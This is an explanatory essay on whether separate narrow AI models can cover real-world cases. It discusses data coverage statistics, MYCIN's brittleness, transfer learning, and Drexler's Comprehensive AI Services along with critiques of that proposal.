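# Can separate narrow AI models, one per domain, cover the range of real-world circumstances?

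## What the question asks

A narrow AI model does one task or serves one domain, and nobody expects it to work outside it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) gives the example of a chess program, which nobody faults for being unable to see or solve algebra problems. One way to automate many kinds of work is to build many such models, one per domain. Critics hold that this plan can never cover the world, because no dataset contains every case. Some reply that many narrow models can cover it together, as long as people can make new ones on demand. Others would rather start from broad pretrained models (also called foundation models), which learn from large and varied data before anyone has chosen a use for them, and which may carry that knowledge into domains where data are scarce.

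The worry about gaps is older than today's models. John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, illustrated it with MYCIN, a program that used symptoms and laboratory results to recommend antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and for meningitis. Within its intended use, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But if a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that. As he explained in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, cholera drains the body of fluid while the antibiotic is still working, and MYCIN, which could not represent illness or death, did not forecast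 what would happen to the patient.

McCarthy called such programs "brittle". They were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended, and they usually didn't indicate when a case fell outside it. But he thought MYCIN worked reasonably well as long as the physician supplied the common sense, since a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea too.

### How a model learns, and from what

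MYCIN used rules that people wrote by hand. Most current models learn from examples instead, so their limits depend heavily on which examples they are trained on.

Suppose a supermarket wants a camera at the till that recognises fruit. Staff take 10,000 photographs and label each with the correct name, and these labelled photographs are the training data. The model is a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. It takes in a photograph and outputs a name. When the name is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the same photograph would produce a slightly better output. It repeats this many times over the whole set, and nobody writes a description of what each fruit looks like. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the early layers of image models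 may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into whole objects.

What the model learns depends on how often each kind of fruit turns up in the pile. A distribution is the full range of possible cases together with the probability of each, such as a high probability for bananas and a low one for quinces. Machine learning traditionally assumes that the cases a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, point out that this assumption often fails for ordinary reasons, such as a camera with a different resolution or a room with different light. Such a difference is called distribution shift. The survey cites a theoretical result that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one, plus half of a measure of how far the two distributions diverge,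 plus a constant that depends on the problem. A model may do much better than this bound, but the more the new shop's distribution differs from the old one's, the less the old test results guarantee.

Even without any shift, some kinds of fruit will be missing from the pile. Suppose the supermarket sells 200 rare varieties, each accounting for one sale in 20,000, and everything else it sells is common. Each rare variety is a negligible share of sales, but together they form a long tail that makes up 1%. A random pile of 10,000 photographs will miss about 121 of them. Those 121 account for roughly 0.6% of sales, so the probability that the next fruit is of a kind missing from the pile is also roughly 0.6%. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

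The supermarket cannot count varieties it has never seen, but it can still estimate the missing mass. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a method, which goes back to Alan Turing, that divides the number of samples whose kind appears exactly once by the total number of samples. About 61 varieties would appear once in this pile of 10,000 photographs, which again gives 0.6%. The method works because a photograph's variety would be missing from the rest of the pile exactly when that photograph is the only one of its kind.

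The estimate depends on how finely the supermarket sorts its fruit. If a bruised quince in a plastic bag counts as a separate kind, more kinds will appear only once and the missing mass will go up. The estimate also assumes that sales keep following the same distribution, so it can't account for a fruit that nobody has grown yet.

A model may still handle a case of an unseen kind correctly if some pattern links it to cases in the data, as a person who knows apples and pears can guess that a quince is a fruit. Without such a pattern, the model has no basis for inferring the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses birthdays as its example. Einstein's appears many times in a language model's training text, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary, and even a very capable model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like these,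 the paper proves that a pretrained model whose confidence matches its accuracy must have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of training examples whose question appears only once.

Coverage is the share of cases met in use that a model, or a set of models, handles acceptably, so it is a separate quantity from missing mass. It can be higher than the training data would suggest if the model extends a pattern to things it never saw, or lower if the model gets familiar things wrong. Because coverage counts every case equally, a medical program could have excellent coverage and still make a fatal mistake with the cholera patient.

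Transfer is the use of what a model learned on one task or domain to do better on another, or to do as well with less data. According to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, it depends on the tasks resembling each other, the two distributions not being too far apart, and the same model suiting both. When these conditions fail, the extra training can do harm, which is called negative transfer. Zhang and colleagues measure this as the error in the target domain after training on both sets of data, minus the error after training on the target data alone. If the till camera misnames 5% of fruit after training on fruit, and 8% after training on fruit and garden tools, the difference is 3 percentage points, so adding the garden tools made it worse. This measure requires labelled examples from the target domain, but people turn to transfer mostly because they have few of those or none.

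### Three gaps, and the border between them

A set of narrow models can leave a user without a good answer for different reasons. Nobody may have built a model for the domain. The domain may have a model, but the case may be so rare that its training data included few or no examples. Or the circumstance may be new to everyone, so that no dataset could have contained it.

The cholera patient's case fell in a missing domain, because MYCIN covered only blood infections and meningitis. McCarthy also mentions Legionnaires' disease, which was new to everyone, since medicine came to understand it only after MYCIN was finished. When a user typed in a bacterium that wasn't in the program, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". This was a much better failure than the one in the cholera case, because the physician knew at once to look elsewhere. For a rare case inside a domain, Rosenzweig, in *Inspect,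 Understand, Overcome* (2021), gives the example of a self-driving car that comes upon a carnival or a bicycle race. The car's model is meant for driving through streets, but these streets look very little like the ones it trained on.

The repairs also differ. Someone can fill a missing domain by building a model for it, if they notice the gap and can gather the data. A rare case needs more examples of its kind, or a model that can handle it without them. A circumstance that is new to everyone has no examples, at least at first, so the system has to reason from what it already knows or hand the case to a person. Such circumstances do not stay new. Once doctors had described Legionnaires' disease, an engineer could have written rules for it, and a program without those rules had an ordinary gap in its coverage.

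Which gap a case belongs to depends partly on where someone has drawn the border of the domain. At its tills, one supermarket chain uses separate models for apples and pears. If a customer puts down a quince, the domain is missing, because no model covers quinces. A rival chain used the same photographs to train a single model for fruit, so at its tills the quince is a rare case inside a domain that has a model. Neither chain has a picture of a quince. A new hybrid that a grower brings to market next spring will also be new to both chains, wherever they put their borders.

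The border between domains still has practical effects. The supermarket with two models needs some way to detect that neither applies to a quince, or the apple model may ring it up as an apple. The fruit model was trained on more shapes and skins, and it may need only a handful of quince pictures to learn to recognize one. But moving the border adds no information about quinces, so some claims in the debate are weaker than they sound. Anyone can truthfully say that every domain has its model by defining domains widely enough and counting all the failures as rare cases, while a critic can define domains so narrowly that every oddity is a domain without a model. Coverage avoids this problem because it counts cases regardless of domain.

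There is also no agreed rule for where one domain ends and another begins. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) gives the standard technical definition: a domain is a set of possible inputs together with their probability distribution, and a task is a set of possible answers together with the function that assigns them. This definition leaves open which inputs belong in the set. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) points out that, for image models, the scope a developer chooses, such as images of the liver, determines which images count as inside the distribution and which count as outside it.

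Language research has had the most trouble defining a domain. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) reports that the field has no agreed definition. *Towards a continuous modeling of natural language domains* (Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin, 2016) argues that it is a mistake to think of domains as separate, with clear edges. One of its examples is the Yahoo! Directory, which sorted websites into thousands of handmade categories. Its editors had to cross-link many of these because they overlapped. Another is a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text that researchers often treat as a single domain, although it contains both news stories and lists of stock prices.

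"Narrow" is loose in the same way. Bengio and colleagues class models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecules as general-purpose AI because people can adapt them to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. A chemist and a hospital manager might well disagree about whether such a model covers one domain or many.

### Three meanings of "one model per domain"

People often mean different things by "specialist model". The strictest version is a model trained from scratch on data from only one domain. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes language models of this kind and uses Timoshenko beam analysis, a part of structural engineering, as an example domain. It argues that out-of-domain questions should produce different internal states in such a model, which might help it recognise them. It also concedes that nobody can say exactly where beam analysis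 ends and general structural mechanics begins, and that a formal test of whether a question belongs to the domain is still an open engineering problem.

More often, people mean a fine-tuned model. A developer takes a model pretrained on broad data and trains it further on a smaller set of data from the one domain where it will be used. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose model trained further on a large body of radiological images. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), the model becomes more reliable on its task but may become less reliable on inputs far from that task.

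The phrase can also refer to one part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a combination of several models of different sizes and capabilities behind one chat window. The user may not know how many models there are. A system of specialists needs routing, which means deciding which model, or part of a model, should handle a given case. The parts of such a system can be models trained from scratch, fine-tuned models or a mixture.

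Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings. If a fruit model trained from scratch on 10,000 photographs fails on quinces, that is evidence against from-scratch specialists with small datasets. It is only weak evidence against a fine-tuned specialist, whose base model's training data may have included quinces in recipes and garden catalogues. A fine-tuned radiology model that beats a general model on chest X-rays shows that specialising can improve performance, but not that narrow training would have been enough, because some unknown part of its skill came from its base model's broad training. Similarly, a product made of many models doesn't show that narrow models can together provide wide coverage if each one is itself a general-purpose model. The claim that separate narrow models can cover the world is boldest, and easiest to test, when it refers to models trained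 from scratch.

### Why people ask

The answer affects what automation costs and who can pay for it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Adapting an existing one takes far less computing power, though often a good deal of human labour, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by a stronger model. If narrow models trained from scratch are good enough, a firm can automate one job without anyone having paid for a general system first, but it must gather new data for each further job and maintain every model as conditions change. If narrow models have to be built from a general one, someone must first pay for the general system, but each new domain then costs comparatively little. The question also matters for AI safety, because it bears on whether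 the benefits of automation require general systems. Developers typically cannot anticipate or test every situation that a system with a very large range of uses will meet. A collection of narrow models, as in Eric Drexler's model of AI services, might deliver much of the benefit while giving each part a job that people can specify and check.

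## The case that narrow models can never cover everything

Critics of the one-model-per-domain plan usually reason along these lines:

1. Real circumstances vary in many respects at once.
2. Any dataset records only a few of the possible combinations.
3. A narrow model is reliable only on cases close to the ones in its training data.
4. So however much data developers collect, some of the cases that come up in use will fall outside what their models can handle.

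Critics apply this argument to collections of models as well as to single ones, because the pooled data of a thousand narrow models is still finite. The claims about variety and data are little more than arithmetic. The argument depends most on the claim that a narrow model is reliable only near its data, which is also the easiest claim to doubt.

### Counting the combinations

A photograph at the supermarket till can vary in the type of fruit, its ripeness and size, the light, the camera angle, the bag and many other factors. Suppose there are twelve such factors, each with five possible values. That makes 5^12, or 244,140,625, combinations, of which a million photographs can show at most 0.41%. If someone then notices a thirteenth factor, such as smears on the camera glass, the number of combinations rises to about 1.2 billion and the share drops to 0.08%. To keep covering the same share,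 the supermarket would need five times as many photographs for each extra factor.

*Deep Nets* (2018), a paper on neural networks with many layers, makes this case for computer vision. It argues that datasets would have to become exponentially large to match the complexity of real images, which it calls clearly impractical, and predicts particular difficulty with video of people interacting with the world. It presents failures at the time, such as mistakes on rare events, as early warnings. But according to the paper, researchers can certainly overcome these problems for some visual domains and tasks.

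A small share of the combinations can cover most photographs, because some combinations are far more common than others. Suppose the twelve factors vary independently, and each takes its usual value 90% of the time and one of four equally likely unusual values the rest of the time. Then the 15,185 combinations with at most three unusual values account for 97.4% of photographs. A random million photographs would show less than 0.41% of all the combinations, but about 97.7% of the fruit that later customers put down would match a combination in those photographs, so the missing mass would be about 2.3%.

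That last 2.3% is stubborn, though. With a hundred million photographs, the missing mass in this example would still be about 0.3%.

### How much is missing, and how quickly it shrinks

Nobody knows the probabilities in a real domain, so a developer has to estimate the missing mass from the data. The supermarket example used the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If 3,000 kinds appear exactly once among 100,000 cases, the estimated missing mass is about 3%.

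The proof is short enough to give in full. Take a kind that comes up with probability p. The chance that it stays away for n cases and then turns up in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. In a sample of n + 1 cases, the chance that this kind appears exactly once is (n + 1) × p(1 − p)ⁿ, because its one appearance can fall in any of n + 1 places. Adding up over all kinds, the expected missing mass after n cases equals the expected number of kinds that appear once in n + 1 cases, divided by n + 1. (In practice people use n for both, which makes almost no difference in a large sample.)

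This holds whatever the probabilities are. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, also show that when the tail is heavy, the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 as the sample grows. The estimate assumes that the cases are independent draws, which they acknowledge can be unrealistic, for instance with the words of a sentence. In a training set, the estimate can easily be too low, which makes the model's coverage look better than it is. If the staff of a fruit shop photograph every crate twenty times, no variety appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the shop still sells varieties that nobody has photographed.

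How quickly more data would help depends on the shape of the tail. In many collections, the r-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to r to the power of −a, for some positive constant a. Statisticians call this a Zipf distribution. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) notes that such distributions are widely observed in modern datasets for recognising objects and labelling text.

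After n cases, most kinds with a probability well above 1/n have appeared, and most with a probability well below it have not. On a Zipf list, a probability of 1/n falls at about rank n^(1/a). The kinds beyond rank r have a combined probability of roughly r^(−(a − 1)) when a > 1. Substituting n^(1/a) for r shows that the missing mass shrinks as n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

At a = 1.5, this exponent is −1/3, so cutting the missing mass to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data. The developer who had a missing mass of 3% after 100,000 cases would need 100 million cases to reduce it to 0.3%. The same cut takes a hundred times as much data at a = 2, and a million times as much at a = 1.2.

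The developer can also estimate a from the sample. Suppose it contains 4,500 kinds, 3,000 of which appear exactly once. According to a result that Ben-Hamou and colleagues give, the fraction of kinds that appear exactly once estimates 1/a, so a is about 1.5. By their formula, another 100,000 cases would then turn up about 2,640 new kinds, but the missing mass would fall only from 3% to about 2.4%.

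In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analyses the simplest learner he can think of, which stores every labelled case, recalls the label when exactly the same item comes up again, and has no answer for anything else. Its expected error equals the missing mass, so on Zipf data its error falls by the same power law.

Researchers have also found that the error of real neural networks falls as a power of the amount of data, often with an exponent below one half. Hutter notes that a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters would normally give an exponent of one half or one. He conjectures that the smaller exponents can only be explained by data of unbounded complexity, in which new kinds never run out. His model is a toy, as he says, and similar curves could have other causes.

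Like coverage, missing mass doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) allows for this by using one exponent, ζ, for how quickly the frequency of features falls with rank, and another, β, for how quickly their contribution to the total error falls. The error from unseen features then shrinks as n to the power of −(β − 1)/ζ. If ζ and β are both 1.5, the power is −1/3, as before. But if rarer cases do more harm each time they occur, so that β is only 1.2, a tenfold cut in the error takes about 30 million times the data. This second calculation is probably more relevant to a medical program like MYCIN.

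All of these power laws assume infinitely many kinds. If the number of kinds is finite, the missing mass eventually falls exponentially, as Hutter and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* show. If the 244 million combinations of fruit photographs were all equally likely, a billion photographs would leave about 1.7% of the probability unseen, and two billion would leave less than 0.03%. So "never" is too strong for a fixed, finite world. With a long tail, however, the rapid fall begins only once even the rarest kinds have had a good chance to appear, which could take far more data than anyone will pay for. The world also isn't fixed, since growers keep breeding new fruit.

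### Jobs that leave few examples

These calculations suppose that a developer with enough money can always collect more cases. For some jobs there are hardly any to collect.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, built an argument on this in 2020 by distinguishing two approaches to AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no extra training because it draws on its experience of other tasks. Ngo compared the task-based approach to electricity, a very general technology that people still had to apply to each use separately. His example of the generalisation-based approach was GPT-2, an early language model that learned only to predict the next word of a text and then did well on many other language tasks.

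Ngo thought of these as the ends of a spectrum, partly because people can divide up tasks in different ways. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then faced human opponents, who play in a different style. One can call that a single task or a transfer of skill from one task to another.

Ngo's main example of a job the task-based approach would struggle with was the chief executive of a company. A chief executive sets the company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing this well depends on the industry, on the company's size, location and culture, on its relations with competitors and governments, and on how all of these will change over decades. Developers can train a game-playing program on vast numbers of simulated games, but simulating a chief executive's circumstances on that scale seemed virtually impossible to him. There are also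 too few chief executives for a model to learn the job from them, because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, often needs billions of steps even for much simpler tasks.

Ngo conceded that the task-based approach might automate most of the tasks even in medicine, law and mathematics if developers could gather the right data. He also expected it to produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did. He didn't rule out a task-based chief executive, if someone made a herculean effort with the help of other task-based systems, but he expected generalisation-based systems to get there first by using skills learned on tasks with more data. This forecast about which approach is quicker is much weaker than the claim that narrow models can never cover such work.

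In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo later explained to Daniel Filan the reasoning behind the distinction between narrow and general intelligence. In a narrow domain, a system can rely on memorised rules of thumb or hold all the information it needs in its weights. This stops working when environments vary widely, the task takes a long time, or data is scarce. A system then needs something "able to get more out of less". The chief executive's job has all of these difficulties at once, so it is an extreme case and weaker evidence about ordinary work.

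The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes a similar argument about more ordinary work. It describes a dinner where a biologist mentioned that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem for deep learning and that they could easily train a model for it. The essay argues that this would not be worth the effort, because the model would have to suit the way this particular lab prepares its slides, and the lab's next small task would need another model. Tasks that depend on judgement and local knowledge differ between workers, and even from day to day for the same worker. The essay concludes that nobody can automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills.

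The essay mainly criticizes the AI companies, which were training broad language models on one workplace skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. The worry about coverage therefore also applies to a broad model if its makers have to add each skill separately.

One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is much more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again on the job. The essay accepts this for common tools but says people underrate how many skills are specific to one company and its circumstances. Its argument is mostly about cost, and it gets weaker as models become cheaper to make. If the biologist could quickly train a good macrophage detector, it would matter less that the detector worked only in her lab.

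### Buying skill

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it unlimited data or building in unlimited prior knowledge. A high score is then weak evidence of how well the system would handle anything else. ARC Prize, an organisation that creates AI benchmarks, has since adopted this argument, adding that skill gained this way masks the system's own ability to generalise.

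The learner that Hutter analysed is the extreme case of a narrow model, a lookup table. Given enough examples of a finite task, it will score 100%, but it can't answer any item outside its table. A chess program isn't a lookup table, but its score also comes partly from what its makers put into it. Chollet therefore proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed.

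According to *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of his proposal, training data and prior knowledge can inflate performance at chess or Go, as he argues. The paper describes efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it captures the whole intuitive notion.

Chollet's point is a good reason not to infer wide coverage from excellent results in one domain. But it is a weaker objection to the plan for narrow models than it may seem, because someone who wants to automate a job may be happy with skill that comes from extensive training data or built-in knowledge, as long as it works. ARC Prize makes this distinction too, calling the automation of most economically valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. To turn Chollet's point into an objection to the plan, a critic must also argue that some skills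 would take too many resources to produce this way. Ngo's example of a chief executive and the example of the biologist's slides are attempts to show this.

### How far does a narrow model reach beyond its data?

Narrow models do generalise within their domains. Developers normally test an image model on photographs that they kept out of its training, and practically every one of these differs from every training photograph in some detail. A model that could handle only what it had already seen would fail the test. The argument so far has assumed that a narrow model is reliable only near its training data, which is false if "near" means "on the same combinations". The number of combinations alone doesn't show how far a narrow model can generalise.

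That depends largely on how the factors combine. Suppose the till has to price the fruit instead of naming it, and each of the twelve factors simply adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The model then has to learn a base price and four adjustments for each factor, which is only 49 numbers. In the best case, 49 well-chosen examples would be enough to work out the price of all 244,140,625 combinations, including those the model had never seen.

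The model has more to learn when factors interact. For example, a bruise may lower the price of a pear but not that of a coconut. If any two factors can interact, the model has 1,105 numbers to learn, and if any three can, it has 15,185. (The earlier example gave the same number because it also counted the ways in which up to three factors can depart from a baseline.) With interactions among up to five factors, the total is 952,913, which is still less than a million. The model needs all 244,140,625 numbers only if all twelve factors can interact at once. So the same million photographs could be far too few or more than enough, depending on how many factors interact at once.

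The model also has to learn which factors act separately, unless its designers build that in. Many image networks, for example, are built on the assumption that a shape stays the same wherever it appears in the picture, so the model doesn't have to learn the shape separately at each position. In Chollet's terms, some of the model's skill comes from its designers' prior knowledge. The drawbacks are usually small, but the assumption has to be true of the domain.

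Rare cases remain a problem even when a model learns rules that it can recombine. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data generated by a grammar that builds larger units out of smaller ones, using some rules often and others rarely, in a Zipf-like pattern. When a network learns to classify this data, its error eventually falls with the same exponent as that of a learner that simply memorises. The network can't rely on memorisation alone, because the probability of meeting any particular item again falls exponentially with the item's length. It is learning rules, but it still needs examples of the rare ones.

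The paper reaches a similar conclusion about predicting the next word or symbol. Rules that lead to rare features take more data to learn, and a network can't deduce them from the common rules. In this task, however, the rules for rare features affect only the level at which the error settles, not the exponent with which it approaches that level.

These results concern artificial grammars, which are much more regular than a hospital or a supermarket. But they suggest that the coverage argument should be based on the number of rules rather than the number of combinations. A narrow fruit model may do well with a familiar pear in unfamiliar light, but it will probably do badly with a fruit that changes colour when chilled if no fruit in its data did so. There may be far fewer rare rules than rare combinations, which would make coverage easier for narrow models, but they will still learn the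 rarest rules slowly from more data of the same kind.

Some cases also follow no general rule that a model could learn from the others. According to *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, the main obstacle to accuracy is a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases, rather than errors in the labels. The paper counts an example as memorised if the model gets its label right after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise. It argues that a model may have to memorise some examples to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases. If so, a narrow model can generalise well across most of its domain and still depend on having seen particular unusual cases.

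An uneven distribution has one advantage for narrow models. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) compares models that learn from power-law data with models that learn from data in which every item is equally common. With power-law data, the error falls steadily as models get larger, because they can learn the most frequent items first. With uniform data, the error hardly falls until models reach a certain size, because no item is common enough for a small model to learn it fully. A small narrow model can therefore be useful for common cases, but this doesn't help it handle rare ones.

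The argument also has to allow for people not seeing every case either. If a system had to see every combination before anyone could trust it with the job, the same standard would rule out every human cashier. A cashier who handled 500 pieces of fruit a day, 250 days a year, for forty years would handle five million pieces, covering at most about 2% of the 244 million combinations.

People don't cover everything either. A cashier who has never seen a quince may ring it up as a pear, or may ask a colleague. It would be unfair to hold a set of narrow models to a standard of complete coverage that the staff they would replace never met. The fair comparison is how often each makes mistakes in the same job, how bad the mistakes are, and whether anyone notices them in time.

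But the comparison with people also supports the critics. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that people don't go through a special training phase to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. A physician could use knowledge from outside MYCIN's domain to see what was wrong with its advice on cholera, without a record of earlier patients with exactly the same combination of symptoms.

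The strong version of the argument fails because narrow models don't necessarily fail on cases missing from their datasets. But a system still has to generalize from the cases it has seen to the ones it hasn't, and adding more examples is often a very inefficient substitute for that.

A narrow model can handle new cases within its domain by using regularities it has learned or assumptions its designers built in. Outside that domain, coverage might come from people who notice a gap and build another model, or from what a broad model has already learned elsewhere. The dispute is over how much each of these can contribute and what resources it would take.

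## The case that many narrow models can cover it together

People who defend narrow models can argue that the set would grow to handle new tasks, without claiming that any fixed set could handle everything. In 2019, Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed such an arrangement, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is an AI system that performs a particular kind of task on request. When someone brings a task that no existing model handles, an automated system builds a model that does. Most of his 200-page report is about whether advanced AI would have to be a single agent with its own goals, and the argument about coverage comes near the end.

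Drexler expected AI systems to divide up knowledge for the same reasons people do. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering separately, because a specialist in one needs to know little about the others. A chemical plant also needs someone to coordinate these specialists, but that job overlaps only slightly with theirs.

### From a request to a model

Drexler pictures a space in which every task has a position and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles marks a service that nobody has developed yet.

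Drexler thought developers might also build this picture into a working system. Neural networks already turn images, sentences and molecules into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that similar things get similar vectors. If developers trained a network to do this for tasks and services together, the system could match a task to a service by finding the nearest vector. The search would be quick. He cites an algorithm that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor.

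Suppose a jam maker wants a camera to grade quinces by ripeness. In this simplified example, each vector has three numbers, which show how much a job involves recognising fruit, judging ripeness and handling text. The request's vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). An existing model that grades pears has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), a supermarket's fruit-naming model has (1, 0, 0), and a translation model has (0, 0, 1). Because these vectors all have length 1, we can calculate their cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The pear grader scores 0.96, the fruit-naming model 0.6 and the translation model 0, so the request goes to the pear grader. Real vectors would have many more numbers, for things such as the type of output and how quickly the answer is needed.

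If the pear grader works well on quinces, no new model is needed. But many pears stay green when they ripen, whereas quinces turn yellow, so the grader might get a third of the quinces wrong. In that case, the request falls in a gap between existing models and goes to a metalearning system, which has learned from earlier training runs how to train new models. The system prompts the jam maker to upload 500 labelled photographs of quinces and spends a few hours fine-tuning the pear grader on them. Drexler describes such a system as a broad tile with a long delay. The first user has to wait, and someone has to supply the data and computing power, but the next jam maker can use the quince grader immediately.

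Suppose the jam maker also wants to reject quinces that have gone brown inside. Photographs of the skin may not contain that information, and if they don't, more of the same training would be useless. Drexler's fallback for the metalearning system is automated AI research and development, which would be slower and more expensive but could fill a wider range of gaps. It might search for a different kind of network, training method or dataset, such as infrared scans of fruit. He expected this research system to delegate much of its work to narrower services too.

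### How many tiles it takes

Drexler concludes that the breadth of each model doesn't determine how much the models cover together. Narrow models can together cover a wide range of tasks, but the narrower they are, the more of them it takes. If tasks vary along twelve dimensions, halving each model's range along every dimension means that it takes 2^12, or 4,096, times as many models to cover the same space.

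Developers don't need to cover every possible task, since nobody wants most of them done. If they build models on demand, they pay only for those someone has asked for. The cost per request then depends on how often a request is of a new kind. In the earlier long-tail example, 3% of cases were of a new kind after 100,000 cases, and about 1.4% still would be after a million. If requests for services followed the same pattern and each new model cost $1,000, building new models would add about $14 to the average request after a million requests. That would be negligible for designing a bridge but far too much for ringing up a pear at a checkout. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has since objected to Drexler's plan because of its cost.

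### Does building on demand escape the shortage of data?

In a 2019 summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained why Drexler called the services comprehensive. Creating a service is itself a task, so there can be a service that does it, perhaps by training a new system or combining several existing ones. If no service exists for some task, that service can create one, so the collection as a whole can perform any task.

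The conclusion follows only if the service that creates services always succeeds, and it can't train a model without training examples. This is a minor problem for the jam maker, because someone who knows that quinces are the problem can buy a hundred and photograph them in an afternoon. The critics' calculations assumed that cases arrive at random. On that assumption, if quinces make up one sale in 20,000, a supermarket would have to photograph about two million pieces of fruit to collect 100 quinces. Building models on demand avoids this shortage when people can identify the missing examples and collect them. It can also work when a computer can generate the examples, as it can for board games.

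Some tasks have few past examples to learn from. The writer Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of Drexler's report (2019), gives the example of planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People who work on such problems rely on a common sense that probably comes from understanding thousands of other domains. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that this requires knowledge that training on the task can't supply, and that it may take new kinds of AI with a fairly complete model of the world and the ability to learn as they go. But Drexler argues that this would still be a service and need not be an agent.

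That may be a good answer to people who worry about agents, but it doesn't help the case for narrow models. A system that reasons about nuclear defence by drawing on everything from gardening to ballistics is a broad model, even if people use it for only one job. A "service" has a limited job but may need broad knowledge to do it. Shah's summary counts superhuman translation as a service, though it would require a detailed understanding of engineering, history and science. By that definition, a thousand services could use one broad model.

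Wei Dai, a commenter on Shah's summary, raised a similar problem when he asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be, since there is little data and past technologies are a poor guide to new ones. A general reasoning system might manage it, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he couldn't really say how to build such a service and was relying on the general trend of AI systems taking on increasingly complex tasks.

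So for tasks of this kind, building models on demand only postpones the shortage. It also does little for a rare case in a domain that already has a model, because people may not realise they need a new one. The same was true of MYCIN's cholera patient, who also couldn't have waited for someone to collect data and train a new program.

### Jobs that are hard to divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed with much of Drexler's forecast. He expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding the law as they do.

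But he doubted that all complex tasks divide neatly into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and essays, drew on wide background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays would share that work.

Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, but not to modules themselves. His reason was that systems that learned their own internal structure were already doing better. Shah had much the same doubt. He expected services to come first because they tend to need less computing power, but thought a single system would do better at most tasks once someone could build it.

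One of Drexler's own examples fits this objection well. He describes a translation system with thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that chooses several of them for each fragment of a sentence. The experts developed their specialities, some of them peculiar, during training rather than being assigned them. This is good evidence that dividing up the work helps, but much weaker evidence that separately built models would work as well, because the experts learned together as parts of one system.

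Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it may be more efficient to combine those services in one system, especially one that can learn new tasks as quickly as people do. He thought a system that learned this quickly would fit badly into Drexler's model, because it would no longer be a service in the intended sense.

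Someone or something also has to combine the services. It's fairly obvious which model to use when the jam maker asks for ripe quinces, but if she asks why her sales are falling, the answer might involve the fruit, a competitor's advertising or a change in the law, and a system has to recognize these possibilities before it can call on the right specialists. Ngo argued that combining modules for new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. He guessed Drexler would reply that the coordinating system could itself consist of limited services, in which case they would disagree about how well such an arrangement could compete with a unified system.

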